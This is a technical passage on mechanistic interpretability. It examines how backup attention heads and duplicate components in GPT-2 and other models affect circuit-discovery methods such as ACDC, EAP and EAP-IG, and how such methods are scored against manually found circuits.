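Wang and colleagues missed the backups in their first search for the IOI circuit. They started at the output and used path patching, which replaces one head's direct contribution to the logits while holding every other head at its clean value. They found three heads that strongly raise the logit difference, the Name Movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number).

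The other classes in the circuit had several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers together to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now had much larger direct effects on the output.

They chose the eight of these heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. All eight mattered more after the knockout, but they are otherwise a mixed group. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to that name's second occurrence.

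Two of the eight heads also can't be backups in the sense of the small model, because they are in too early a layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can respond only to heads in earlier layers. The Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10, so heads 9.0 and 9.7 output exactly the same thing with or without them. The direct effects of 9.0 and 9.7 can have grown only because something later, such as an MLP, treated the same output differently. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to 9.6 and 9.9 but not to 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to all three Name Movers.

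Gong and colleagues later measured in more detail how the backups take over. On their prompts, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so they were already weakly active before the removal. Their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the Name Movers.

To test whether the backups' response kept the model working, researchers removed the Name Movers and held the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backups' response had therefore made up for about two thirds of the loss.

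However, the backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice the 0.57 the model lost when their outputs were frozen. Other components may have compensated for the frozen backups. Part of the rise may also have come from a change in how strongly the model weighted the same outputs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, led GPT-2 small to compensate for missing parts. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear why or how the compensation happens. Some of it came from the Negative Name Movers rather than the backups, because they suppressed the correct name less after the knockout.

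### Self-repair and normalisation

Wang and colleagues also left open whether anything similar happens outside IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described such compensation in language models. Researchers now usually call it self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified two mechanisms that need no backup head. One is a change in normalisation. The other is anti-erasure, in which a component that normally cancels part of another's output stops doing so once that output is gone.

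Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything else is larger after the division. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of the right name, and the rest of the stream has size 8 in a perpendicular direction. The stream's size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the name signal after division is 0.6. Removing one head leaves a signal of 3 and a size of √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.54, which gives 0.35. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the signal would have been 0.30. Normalisation therefore makes up about a sixth of the loss, even though the remaining head's output hasn't changed.

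This rescaling could explain part of the growth in heads 9.0 and 9.7. Gong and colleagues checked how much it matters on IOI by repeating the removal with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value from the intact model. They measured each head's importance by how much the output changed when they removed that head too. The Backup Name Movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of it. Among the remaining heads, the average change in importance fell below zero, so small increases elsewhere in the network may be due entirely to rescaling. These figures measure the importance of individual heads, not the share of the lost logit difference that normalisation restores.

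### Cutting an edge or removing a whole head

In the small model, a primary that inhibits its backup, B, has two outgoing edges, one to the output and one to B. Whether B switches on depends on which edge a researcher cuts.

| Intervention | Output receives from x | B receives from x | B's output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cut x → output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cut x → B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
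| remove x entirely | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| remove x and B | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Cutting only the edge from the primary head x to the output destroys the behaviour, because the backup head B still receives the inhibiting signal and stays off. Removing x entirely leaves the behaviour unchanged, because B switches on. An edge cut therefore shows how much x contributes in normal operation but does not reveal the backup, while removing x makes it look unimportant.

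In the IOI circuit, the Name Movers stood out during path patching because no backup head could respond. Wang and colleagues found the backups only after they knocked out whole heads. Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing the heads separately underestimates their combined effect.

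### What ACDC does with a backup

Each algorithm's definition determines what it would do with the small model. B must come after x to respond to it, so ACDC by default tests B's edge to the output first, while x is intact. B outputs 0 in both the clean and the corrupted run, so replacing one value with the other changes nothing, and ACDC deletes the edge. It then tests the edge from x to the output and keeps it, because removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0. The edges into B can no longer affect the output, so ACDC deletes them too.

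On the real IOI circuit, this order means ACDC tests backup heads 11.9, 11.2, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 before all three Name Movers. It tests 9.7 after Name Movers 10.0 and 9.9, and 9.0 after all three. But if ACDC keeps the Name Movers' edges to the output, the Name Movers are still in place when it tests 9.7 and 9.0, as they are for the other six backups.

If ACDC instead tests the edge from x to the output first, x still inhibits B through their shared edge, so the output falls to 0. ACDC therefore keeps x and later deletes B as useless. The search order decides which of two duplicates survives, but ACDC keeps this primary over its backup in either order.

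The order of testing would matter again in a version of ACDC that removed whole heads. If it tested x first, the backup B would switch on, the output would stay at 1, and the algorithm would delete x. Removing B would then destroy the behaviour, so the final circuit would contain only B, which contributes nothing when the model runs normally.

Real backups usually contribute something before the primary fails, so ACDC can keep them if τ is low enough. It may also keep the edge that inhibits the backup, since cutting that edge raises the backup's output and changes the model's prediction. But a threshold that low would also keep many edges from components with similarly small effects and no backup role.

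### Why averaging gradients doesn't help here

EAP gives an input to the OR gate a score of zero because the gradient is zero. A dormant backup also scores zero, but because its output doesn't change between the two prompts.

| Edge | Change in the sender's output | Gradient in the clean run | EAP score | Score with an exact path average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one input → OR gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
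| B → output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out the signs. Averaging the gradient raises the duplicate's score but not the backup's, because EAP-IG still multiplies the backup's average gradient by a change of 0. Taking more steps along the path makes no difference.

EAP and EAP-IG vary the prompt but never disable the primary. On the corrupted prompt, x is off, but so is u, the signal the backup B needs to take over. If x and u rise together along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, B stays off throughout.

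The values u and x might not rise together. If u grows steadily and x switches on only halfway along the path, B is briefly active, and its incoming edges can get a positive score. Its edge to the output still scores zero, because the formula uses B's output only at the two ends of the path. Hanna and colleagues' procedure builds a circuit backwards from the output, so it would never reach B.

The Backup Name Movers aren't fully dormant, so EAP-IG can give them some credit. Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separate the eight backups from the other heads in GPT-2 small, excluding the three Name Movers. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen one of the other heads. A value of 0.5 means chance performance.

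| Score, computed on the intact model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| removing each head separately | 0.603 |
| attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |

EAP-IG performs close to chance at identifying backup heads. Actually removing each head does hardly better, so the quality of the gradient estimate isn't the main obstacle. GradDrop does best of these three, which is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' expectation that it would help a little when later components compensate. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, does far better because it compares each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads.

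### Learned masks can keep either path

Edge Pruning can find two equally good circuits in the small model. One keeps the edges from the prompt to x and from x to the output. The other keeps the edges from the prompt to B and from B to the output, but leaves out the edge from x to B. The omitted edge carries its corrupted value of 0, so nothing inhibits B and it outputs 1. Both circuits reproduce the model's output with two edges each.

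If most masks start open, training probably keeps the primary and prunes B. B's current output is then 0, the same as its corrupted output, so its mask doesn't affect the prediction, and only the size penalty acts on the mask, pushing it towards 0. The result isn't certain, because the random draws could occasionally switch B on by closing the edge from x. If training kept B instead, the circuit would be faithful but would contain a route that the model doesn't normally use.

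An objective based on faithfulness and size doesn't reward keeping both a component and its backup. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Wang and colleagues built a simplified circuit that left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers along with a few other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their 26-head circuit. But when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the simplified circuit and the full model, the full model did much better.

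DiscoGP's completeness loss does penalize leaving out the backup, B. If the circuit contains only x, the rest of the model still contains B, which switches on when x is removed and produces the right answer. The loss would then be high until the circuit also included B.

### A search for backups in animacy circuits

One way to look for a backup is to remove the circuit an algorithm has found and run the algorithm again on what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) applies this method to GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task tests whether a model predicts a person after prompts like "The bridge was inspected by the" (such as "engineer") and a thing after prompts like "The bridge was flooded by the" (such as "storm"). The metric is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar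 number of nouns for things.

Researchers used EAP-IG to rank each model's edges and chose the smallest circuit they tested that had a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They then removed either the whole circuit or only its 20 highest-ranked edges, reran EAP-IG, and recorded the highest faithfulness of any new circuit.

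| Model | Original circuit | Best new circuit after removing the whole circuit | Best new circuit after removing the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.86 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

Punzo and colleagues recovered almost nothing and conclude that there is no strong, compact backup circuit under this setup. They caution that the test could miss some forms of redundancy, such as a backup spread over a much larger set of edges or one that only a different objective or dataset would reveal.

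Another of their experiments makes a large, diffuse backup less likely, at least on this dataset. When they removed the top 20 edges and left the rest of the model in place, faithfulness fell to between 0.014 and 0.056. A diffuse backup that could take over after this removal should have kept the score higher, whether or not EAP-IG could find its edges. When they removed other sets of 20 highly ranked edges, faithfulness never fell below 0.58.

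A more serious limitation is that the removed edges may also feed the backup. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the most important in these circuits, and it seems to prepare information about the verb that later components use. Cutting it could disable both the normal route and any backup. The same could happen on IOI if someone removed the S-Inhibition Heads along with the Name Movers, since the backups may need the same information about which name to avoid.

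Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups by removing only the heads that write the answer and leaving the earlier heads intact. The closest equivalent for animacy would be to remove the later MLPs, which contribute most directly to the choice between people and things, and keep the first MLP so that a backup would still receive the information about the verb.

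## What do comparisons with manually found circuits show?

Researchers had already found several circuits by hand, including the IOI circuit, before they automated the search. They can test an algorithm by running it on the same task as a manual circuit and counting how many of that circuit's edges it finds. The count is hard to interpret when the manual circuit contains duplicate components, because an algorithm that keeps only one copy of each scores poorly even though its circuit works.

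### Scoring a circuit by its edges

Every edge in the model either belongs to the manual circuit or doesn't, and the algorithm either keeps it or doesn't. Two rates summarise the result:

true positive rate = manual-circuit edges kept / all manual-circuit edges

false positive rate = other edges kept / all other edges

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, both of which rise as the user loosens the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if the algorithm finds every manual-circuit edge before any other edge, and about 0.5 if it picks edges at random.

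An algorithm can have a high AUC and still include many wrong edges, because so few edges belong to the circuit. The version of the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues used contains 1,041 of the 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small. A false positive rate of 3% therefore means 956 wrong edges, almost as many as the whole manual circuit contains. An edge from the manual circuit also raises the AUC if the algorithm ranks it 3,000th, because it outranks more than 90% of the edges outside that circuit, but an algorithm's circuit of a few hundred top-ranked edges would not include it.

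ACDC returns whole circuits instead of scores, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and joined the points with "pessimistic" segments, which are steps drawn as if performance did not improve between one tested threshold and the next. With few good points, the area under the curve can fall below 0.5 even if the algorithm isn't worse than chance.

Suppose a manual circuit lists both inputs of five OR gates, ten edges in all. ACDC keeps one input of each gate, so its output is perfect but its true positive rate is 0.5. If the two inputs of each gate are exact copies, no positive threshold raises this rate, so the area under the stepped ROC curve is also 0.5, the same as for random selection.

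The opposite error is just as easy to construct:

| Manual circuit | Edges kept | True positive rate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| five OR gates, all of them needed | one input of each gate | 5/10 | complete |
| five OR gates, all of them needed | both inputs of four gates | 8/10 | none |
| a chain of ten edges | nine of the ten | 9/10 | none |

The score drops when an algorithm prunes a duplicate without harming the circuit, but it barely drops when pruning one link of a chain ruins the circuit.

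### ACDC's scores

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with HISP and Subnetwork Probing (SP) on three language tasks. These are the edge AUCs when removed edges carry corrupted values:

| Task | Metric | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| IOI | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
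| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |

With KL divergence, ACDC did best on every task. With the other metrics, it came last on IOI and Greater-Than.

The KL figures for HISP are odd. Like EAP, HISP uses the gradient in the clean run, so it should not have been able to rank components by KL divergence. Rounding errors or a detail of the code may have produced the ranking. It seems fairer to compare each method on its better metric, which narrows ACDC's lead over HISP on IOI (0.869 against 0.836).

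The best-known result from these tests is that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on Greater-Than, all of them in the manual circuit, and found all five of its component types. But the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of them. Finding all five types also doesn't show whether ACDC kept duplicate components, since one member of each type is enough. This run used the probability difference, the metric on which ACDC's AUC was only 0.461. That low AUC is compatible with a circuit that has no wrong edges, because the area under the steps would be 0.26 if the 68-edge circuit were the only one tested.

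On IOI, ACDC with a τ of 0.0575 found nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues say that these nine are sufficient to do the task. They write in one passage that the nine come from three classes, Previous Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, but in the next that the circuit has no Previous Token Heads. They may have named the wrong class in the first passage. According to Wang and colleagues, Previous Token Heads work by feeding Induction Heads, so a circuit with only those three classes would be missing the step between Previous Token Heads and the other two.

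If three classes is the right number, the circuit contains none of the eight Backup Name Movers. It also lacks the two Negative Name Movers, so the other seven missing heads come from the remaining classes. Some of those seven may be duplicates, since Chen and colleagues found OR gates among these classes. But the test used 50 prompts from a single sentence template, and a head that matters for other templates may have little effect on this one.

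### Heads that do harm

An algorithm can leave a head out of the circuit because another head does the same job or because the head makes the right answer less likely. These two causes require different remedies.

In the two-token example, the full model gives John a probability of 0.9. Removing an exact duplicate leaves that unchanged, but removing a head that suppresses the right name might raise it to 0.95. The logit difference would then rise from 2.2 to 2.9, and the KL divergence would be 0.021.

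| Head | Maximise logit difference, any τ | KL, τ = 0.0575 | KL, τ = 0.00398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact duplicate | delete | delete | delete |
| harmful head | delete | delete | keep |

When ACDC maximises the logit difference, it deletes the harmful head because the circuit scores better without it. KL divergence penalises any change in the output, so with a low enough threshold ACDC keeps the harmful head but still deletes the duplicate.

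The results on IOI fit this. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the Negative Name Movers at any threshold when they maximised the logit difference. With KL divergence and a threshold of τ = 0.00398, they recovered both, heads 10.7 and 11.10. A low threshold also brings in many other components. That circuit had 443 edges, and several of its heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11, don't appear in the manual circuit.

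These extra heads count as false positives, but they may be real parts of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues missed. This circuit also could not have scored well on true positives, because the rate would have been 43% even if all 443 edges had been in the manual circuit.

### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues scored EAP and ACDC against the same three manual circuits. EAP had the largest AUC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third, probably Docstring, where ACDC had already reached 0.982 and left little room for improvement. Since EAP is also far faster, they conclude that it outperforms all previous methods.

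This is surprising for a method that gives both inputs of a saturated OR gate a score of zero. One explanation is that real copies are inexact, so their edges still get small scores. A small score is enough to rank an edge above tens of thousands of others that score almost nothing, which raises the AUC even if the edge would miss the cutoff for any circuit of a useful size. The highest-scoring edges mostly belonged to the manual circuit. On IOI, only six edges outside it scored beyond ±0.25, but this count doesn't show how many of the manual circuit's own edges scored close to zero.

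Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the circuits that EAP returned for Docstring, which gave better results than EAP alone. ACDC can only delete edges, so the gain must come from removing wrong edges from a larger EAP circuit. The combination can't recover a pair of duplicates that EAP has dropped, and where EAP has kept both copies, ACDC will tend to delete one. Syed and colleagues recommend the combination for future work, which is sensible for finding small circuits but not for finding every copy.

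### A high overlap with an unfaithful circuit

Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap with a manual circuit is no substitute for testing whether a circuit works. They found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

Counting components is more lenient than counting edges, because a head counts as found once the circuit includes any of its edges. But edge overlap doesn't reliably indicate faithfulness either. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges shared more edges with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's circuit did, yet it was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the single edge from the input to the first MLP.

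Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks. If a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks, the circuit for one should work on the other. Across pairs of tasks, this cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of components in common, but most of the correlation comes from easy cases: circuits with almost nothing in common don't work on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits do. Between these extremes, overlap predicts little. For example, the circuits for hypernymy and capital–country have a component overlap of 0.58 (the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits). The hypernymy circuit is 61% faithful on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit is only 20% faithful on hypernymy. Overlap can't predict both numbers, and neither can any other measure that is the same in both directions.

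They suggest weighting each edge by its importance score, so that a missing essential edge would count more than a missing trivial one. This would help with the edge into the first MLP, but it would hide the omission of duplicates. If the weights come from patching single edges, both inputs to an OR gate get zero weight, so a circuit could omit both without penalty.

Overlap may still be useful. Hanna and colleagues point out that if a manual circuit is complete, overlap with it measures completeness instead of faithfulness. In the example of the five OR gates, the true positive rate of 0.5 correctly shows that half the inputs are missing, though it is a poor guide to whether the circuit works. High faithfulness with low overlap is therefore a reason to look for missing copies. This inference depends on the manual circuit being complete, which Hanna and colleagues doubt.

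### Equal sizes, different results

The comparisons so far favour gradient methods or put them close to ACDC, but the results from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentioned earlier favour ACDC. They come from a copying task, in which a model sees a random sequence of words, some distracting words, and then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. In the three models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept roughly 3–9% of the edges and retained 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size retained 2–15%.

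The explanation given there is that gradient methods rank edges independently and keep the top k, which can leave a set of edges that don't connect. Redundancy makes this more likely. Suppose two identical routes, each with three edges in a row, end at an OR gate. With an exact path average, all six edges score 0.5, so small errors determine their ranking. A circuit limited to three of these edges contains a complete route only if all three come from the same route. This is true of two of the 20 ways to choose three edges from six, so the chance is 10%.

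ACDC doesn't have this problem, because it deletes one route entirely and keeps all of the other. Both methods keep three of the six edges, so both have a true positive rate of 50% against a manual circuit that lists both routes, even though ACDC's circuit always works and the other method's circuit usually doesn't.

A better selection rule is the greedy search that Hanna and colleagues use, which builds the circuit backwards from the output. In this example, it raises the chance of a complete route from 10% to 50%. They found that it gave more faithful circuits than keeping the top k.

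The results also depend on how success is measured. On the copying task, an answer counts as right only if the correct token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. A circuit can restore most of the logit difference between two chosen tokens and still have zero accuracy if a third token scores higher than both. On IOI, where Hanna and colleagues used the logit difference, EAP-IG's circuits reached a faithfulness of about 0.6 with no more than 3% of the edges. Comparing circuits of equal size also favors ACDC, because the sizes came from ACDC's circuits and because ACDC selects edges by running the partly pruned model, which is close to how the researchers then scored the circuits. A useful next test would measure how much larger EAP-IG's circuits have to be before they work.

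Researchers could easily miss such failures if they score circuits at the level of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares running a circuit with only its selected edges to running it with every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Including the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also restores any connection that a duplicate head has lost, as long as the head keeps another connection.

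### How good are the manual circuits?

Conmy and colleagues warn that their ground truth isn't fully reliable, since the people who found these circuits probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. Their own measurements support this:

| Task | Edges in the manual circuit | Full model's score | Manual circuit's score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 4.11 (logit difference) | 3.24 | 0.44 |
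| Greater-Than | 262 | 84% (probability difference) | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.48 (logit difference) | −1.6 | 1.1 |

On Docstring, where ACDC's AUC was highest, the manual circuit favours the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Janiak, who studied this task in 2023, had tested eight heads with all the connections between them. The manual circuit's 37 edges are the ones they thought most important, but they had no software to test those edges.

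Judging ACDC's circuits by their similarity to the manual circuit therefore ranks a worse-performing circuit above a better one. With a τ of 0.095, ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembles the manual one but has a logit difference of −1.7. With a τ of 0.005, it found a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the full model's. At least 221 of those 258 edges count as false positives, because the manual circuit has only 37. ACDC also found head 1.0, which this manual circuit lacks but Heimersheim and Janiak themselves later added to improve performance.

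For IOI and Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues also had to turn a diagram of head classes into a list of edges. They connected every member of one class to every member of the next, so four S-Inhibition Heads and three Name Movers give twelve edges, whether or not each one matters. If two of the four S-Inhibition Heads are enough, an algorithm that keeps only those two misses half of these edges. Their choices about what to include were also partly practical. On Greater-Than, they left out most of the early connections to one group of heads, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. On IOI, they added all the connections between the heads and the MLPs, while Hanna and colleagues left MLPs out of the same circuit. AUCs from different papers therefore may not be comparable, even when both papers refer to "the IOI circuit".

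The manual IOI circuit includes backups because Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers and looked for heads that took over. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG don't do this. An algorithm that found every head that matters in normal operation, but no backups, would find at most 18 of the 26 heads, or 69%. On tasks where people didn't run this experiment, they might have listed fewer redundant heads, and the same algorithm would then score better. Differences in AUC between tasks may therefore reflect how thoroughly people searched more than how well an algorithm handles redundancy.

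### Models with known circuits

One way around these problems is to use models whose circuits are certain. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the same two models compiled by Tracr on which Edge Pruning later succeeded. When they removed edges by setting them to zero, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly, with an AUC of 1. With corrupted values, it scored only 0.679 on the program that computes proportions and 0.200 on the one that reverses lists. (They also write that ACDC beat the other methods at reversing lists, but their table gives HISP 0.577.)

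The low scores result from how the prompts were corrupted, not from redundancy. Some parts of these models depend only on a token's position, so their output stays the same when a corrupted prompt contains different tokens. Conmy and colleagues could recover such parts only by also randomising the position information.

ACDC reportedly found the right circuit in both models at any positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros. If either circuit had contained two exact copies of a component, ACDC would have deleted one of them at every such threshold. Neither circuit therefore contains exact duplicates, so success on these models can't show that a method would keep them.

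Compiled models have weights unlike those of trained models. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) therefore uses the compiled model as a template for training a new transformer to perform the same computation with the same circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) added eight such models to the benchmark and reran several methods on 16 held-out test models. Neither compiling a program nor training the new transformer deliberately adds duplicate components. A duplicate could still arise if a program happened to compute the same thing twice or if training produced one by accident, but it wouldn't provide a test with a known answer, as a deliberately planted pair would.

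Even with known circuits, the ranking of methods depends on how one draws the curve. When Tan and colleagues scored circuits at ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median AUC, but ACDC had the highest when they used every threshold each method offers. Little redundancy in these circuits would explain why ACDC did well, but the result could have other causes.

On these models also, the method that finds more of the known circuit isn't always the one that better preserves behaviour, so mistakes in the manual circuits can't fully explain the mismatch. The graph-learning method that Tan and colleagues propose was better at finding the known edges than the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks whole components, but Subnetwork Probing was better at preserving the model's behaviour. As Tan and colleagues point out, a set of edges can preserve behaviour without containing the known circuit.

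The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies less on a known correct circuit. Its main scores measure how faithful a method's circuits are at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Researchers can compute these scores without a manually found circuit, so they can test methods on ordinary language models, where any duplicate components arose in training and their number is unknown. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that the version of EAP-IG that mixes input embeddings has the best average performance on MIB. In the 2025 shared task based on the benchmark, Mondorf and colleagues improved on EAP-IG by combining it with Edge Pruning and other methods.

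EAP-IG can do well on MIB and badly at ACDC's circuit sizes, partly because MIB averages over sizes from 0 to 100% of the edges. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges take up only a tenth of that range, so a method whose circuits fail at 3% but work at 20% can still get a good average.

MIB's scores also reward methods for dropping duplicates, whereas comparisons with manual circuits penalize them for leaving a copy out. Suppose that five OR gates, with two inputs each, contribute equally to the output. If a method ranks one input of every gate ahead of the spare inputs, the top five edges give the full output. If it ranks the inputs pair by pair, the top five edges cover only three gates and give 60% of the output, and it needs nine edges for all of it. Both rankings contain the same ten edges, but the first gets a better score because it puts the duplicates last.

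### Interactions between pairs of edges

Tan and colleagues also give a way to state mathematically what is missing from all single-edge scores. Let δ₁ be the change in the metric from patching edge 1 alone, δ₂ the change from patching edge 2 alone, and δ₁₂ the change from patching both. The interaction between the edges is

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

It is zero when the two effects simply add up. Using each gate's output as the metric and starting from the clean run gives:

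| Gate | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₁₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The sign distinguishes all three gates, which EAP-IG's scores can't do. Tan and colleagues note that averaging gradients along a path can pick up such effects, but it divides them among individual edges without showing which pair of edges they came from.

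However, the interaction between two edges doesn't reveal a dormant backup. In the small model in which a primary x inhibits its backup B, cutting both edges to the output does no more damage than cutting x's edge alone, so the interaction is 0. Removing the two components entirely gives an interaction of −1, which reveals the backup.

For small changes, Tan and colleagues show that the interaction between two edges into the same receiver is approximately

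I ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the changes on the two edges, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the receiver's input, taken in the clean run. This is the cross term that Zhang and Wang left out of their correction to the gradient. It can fail for the same reason as EAP, since a gate may be flat around the clean point. For changes of any size, they derive an exact version that averages the curvature over every combination of the two changes:

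I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ d₁ᵀ ∇²L(u₀ + s d₁ + r d₂) d₂ ds dr

Here L is the metric, u₀ is the receiver's clean input, and s and r measure how far each edge has moved towards its corrupted value.

The function 1 − (1 − x)²(1 − y)² shows the difference. It is smooth, as the formula requires, and matches the OR gate in all four rows of its truth table. In the clean run, where x and y are both 1, all the second derivatives are 0, so the approximation gives an interaction of 0. With the edges partly corrupted, the mixed derivative is −4sr. The average of sr over all combinations of s and r is 1/4, so the exact interaction is −1, as in the table. Averaging fixes the approximation here much as it does in EAP-IG, but over a square instead of a line. The original ReLU gate isn't smooth, but patching its edges separately and together still gives the interaction.

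Tan and colleagues indirectly test the practical value of this idea by training a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. The network's prediction for each edge can therefore take the surrounding edges into account. Its median AUC on the 16 test models was 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when they removed the connections that carry the information.

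The drop was larger on a stricter test that allowed no more edges than the true circuit contains. The median share of selected edges that were correct fell from 53% to 38%, and the median share of the true circuit that the network found fell from 46% to 30%. Looking at edges in context therefore seems to help, though Tan and colleagues say that interactions may not be the only reason. On this test, ACDC and EAP did better than the network on both measures, despite slightly lower AUCs. The network learns from the known circuits of its training models, so it would need examples with duplicates to learn to keep both copies.

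## How can a missing copy be detected and recovered?

Running a circuit on its own can't show that a duplicate is missing. One input of an OR gate already gives the full output, so adding the other makes the circuit larger without changing its faithfulness score. Chen and colleagues state that, in general, the smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. An algorithm that finds small, faithful circuits will therefore drop the spare copies.

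Two tests can detect a missing copy. Wang and colleagues remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compare the results. Several later papers remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour survives.

### The two tests on the three gates

In the table below, x and y are the only parts a circuit can include or leave out. The fourth column gives the largest incompleteness score, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, over all choices of K. A circuit with nothing missing has 0 in each of the last three columns.

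| Gate | Inputs in the circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness score | Model's output without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the circuit from the model reveals a missing OR input, because the gate still works without the circuit. It doesn't reveal a missing AND input, because removing either input switches an AND gate off. Faithfulness detects a missing AND input but not a missing OR input, so the two measures are most useful together. The incompleteness score detects every case in the table, because it equals the faithfulness gap when K is empty.

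The removal test needs only one altered run per prompt, however large the circuit is. Computing the incompleteness score exactly as defined takes far more computation because it requires checking every subset of the circuit, and the 443-edge IOI circuit that ACDC found has about 10^133 subsets.

However, most of those subsets aren't needed to find a duplicate that ACDC has dropped. ACDC deletes all the surplus copies, so the one it keeps is essential to the circuit but not to the model, and setting K to that single edge reveals the difference. Testing every edge this way takes two runs per edge, or 886 for the 443-edge circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues ran this kind of check on their Edge Pruning circuits, as described earlier.

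If a circuit keeps two of three copies, removing one copy at a time won't reveal that the third is missing. Removing either one leaves the behavior of both the circuit and the model unchanged, so K has to contain both. A circuit with 443 edges has 97,903 pairs to try. EAP-IG and manual searches are more likely than ACDC to produce such a circuit because they can keep several copies.

A high incompleteness score can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' greedy search found sets of heads that gave their IOI circuit very high scores, but most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The search gave similarly high scores for their simplified circuit, which lacks all eight Backup Name Movers. Greedy search, the most demanding version of the test, therefore didn't distinguish a circuit with the known backups from one without them, although tests using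 random subsets and whole classes of heads did.

Niels and Iván point out that the score only measures the effect of removing parts of the circuit, not of adding anything to it. It can show that a copy is missing without showing which component it is, and it can even be high when nothing is missing. In their example, two components always output +1 and −1. A circuit with the useful component A and the +1 component fails the test, but passes when the +1 component is deleted.

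### When removing the circuit proves too little

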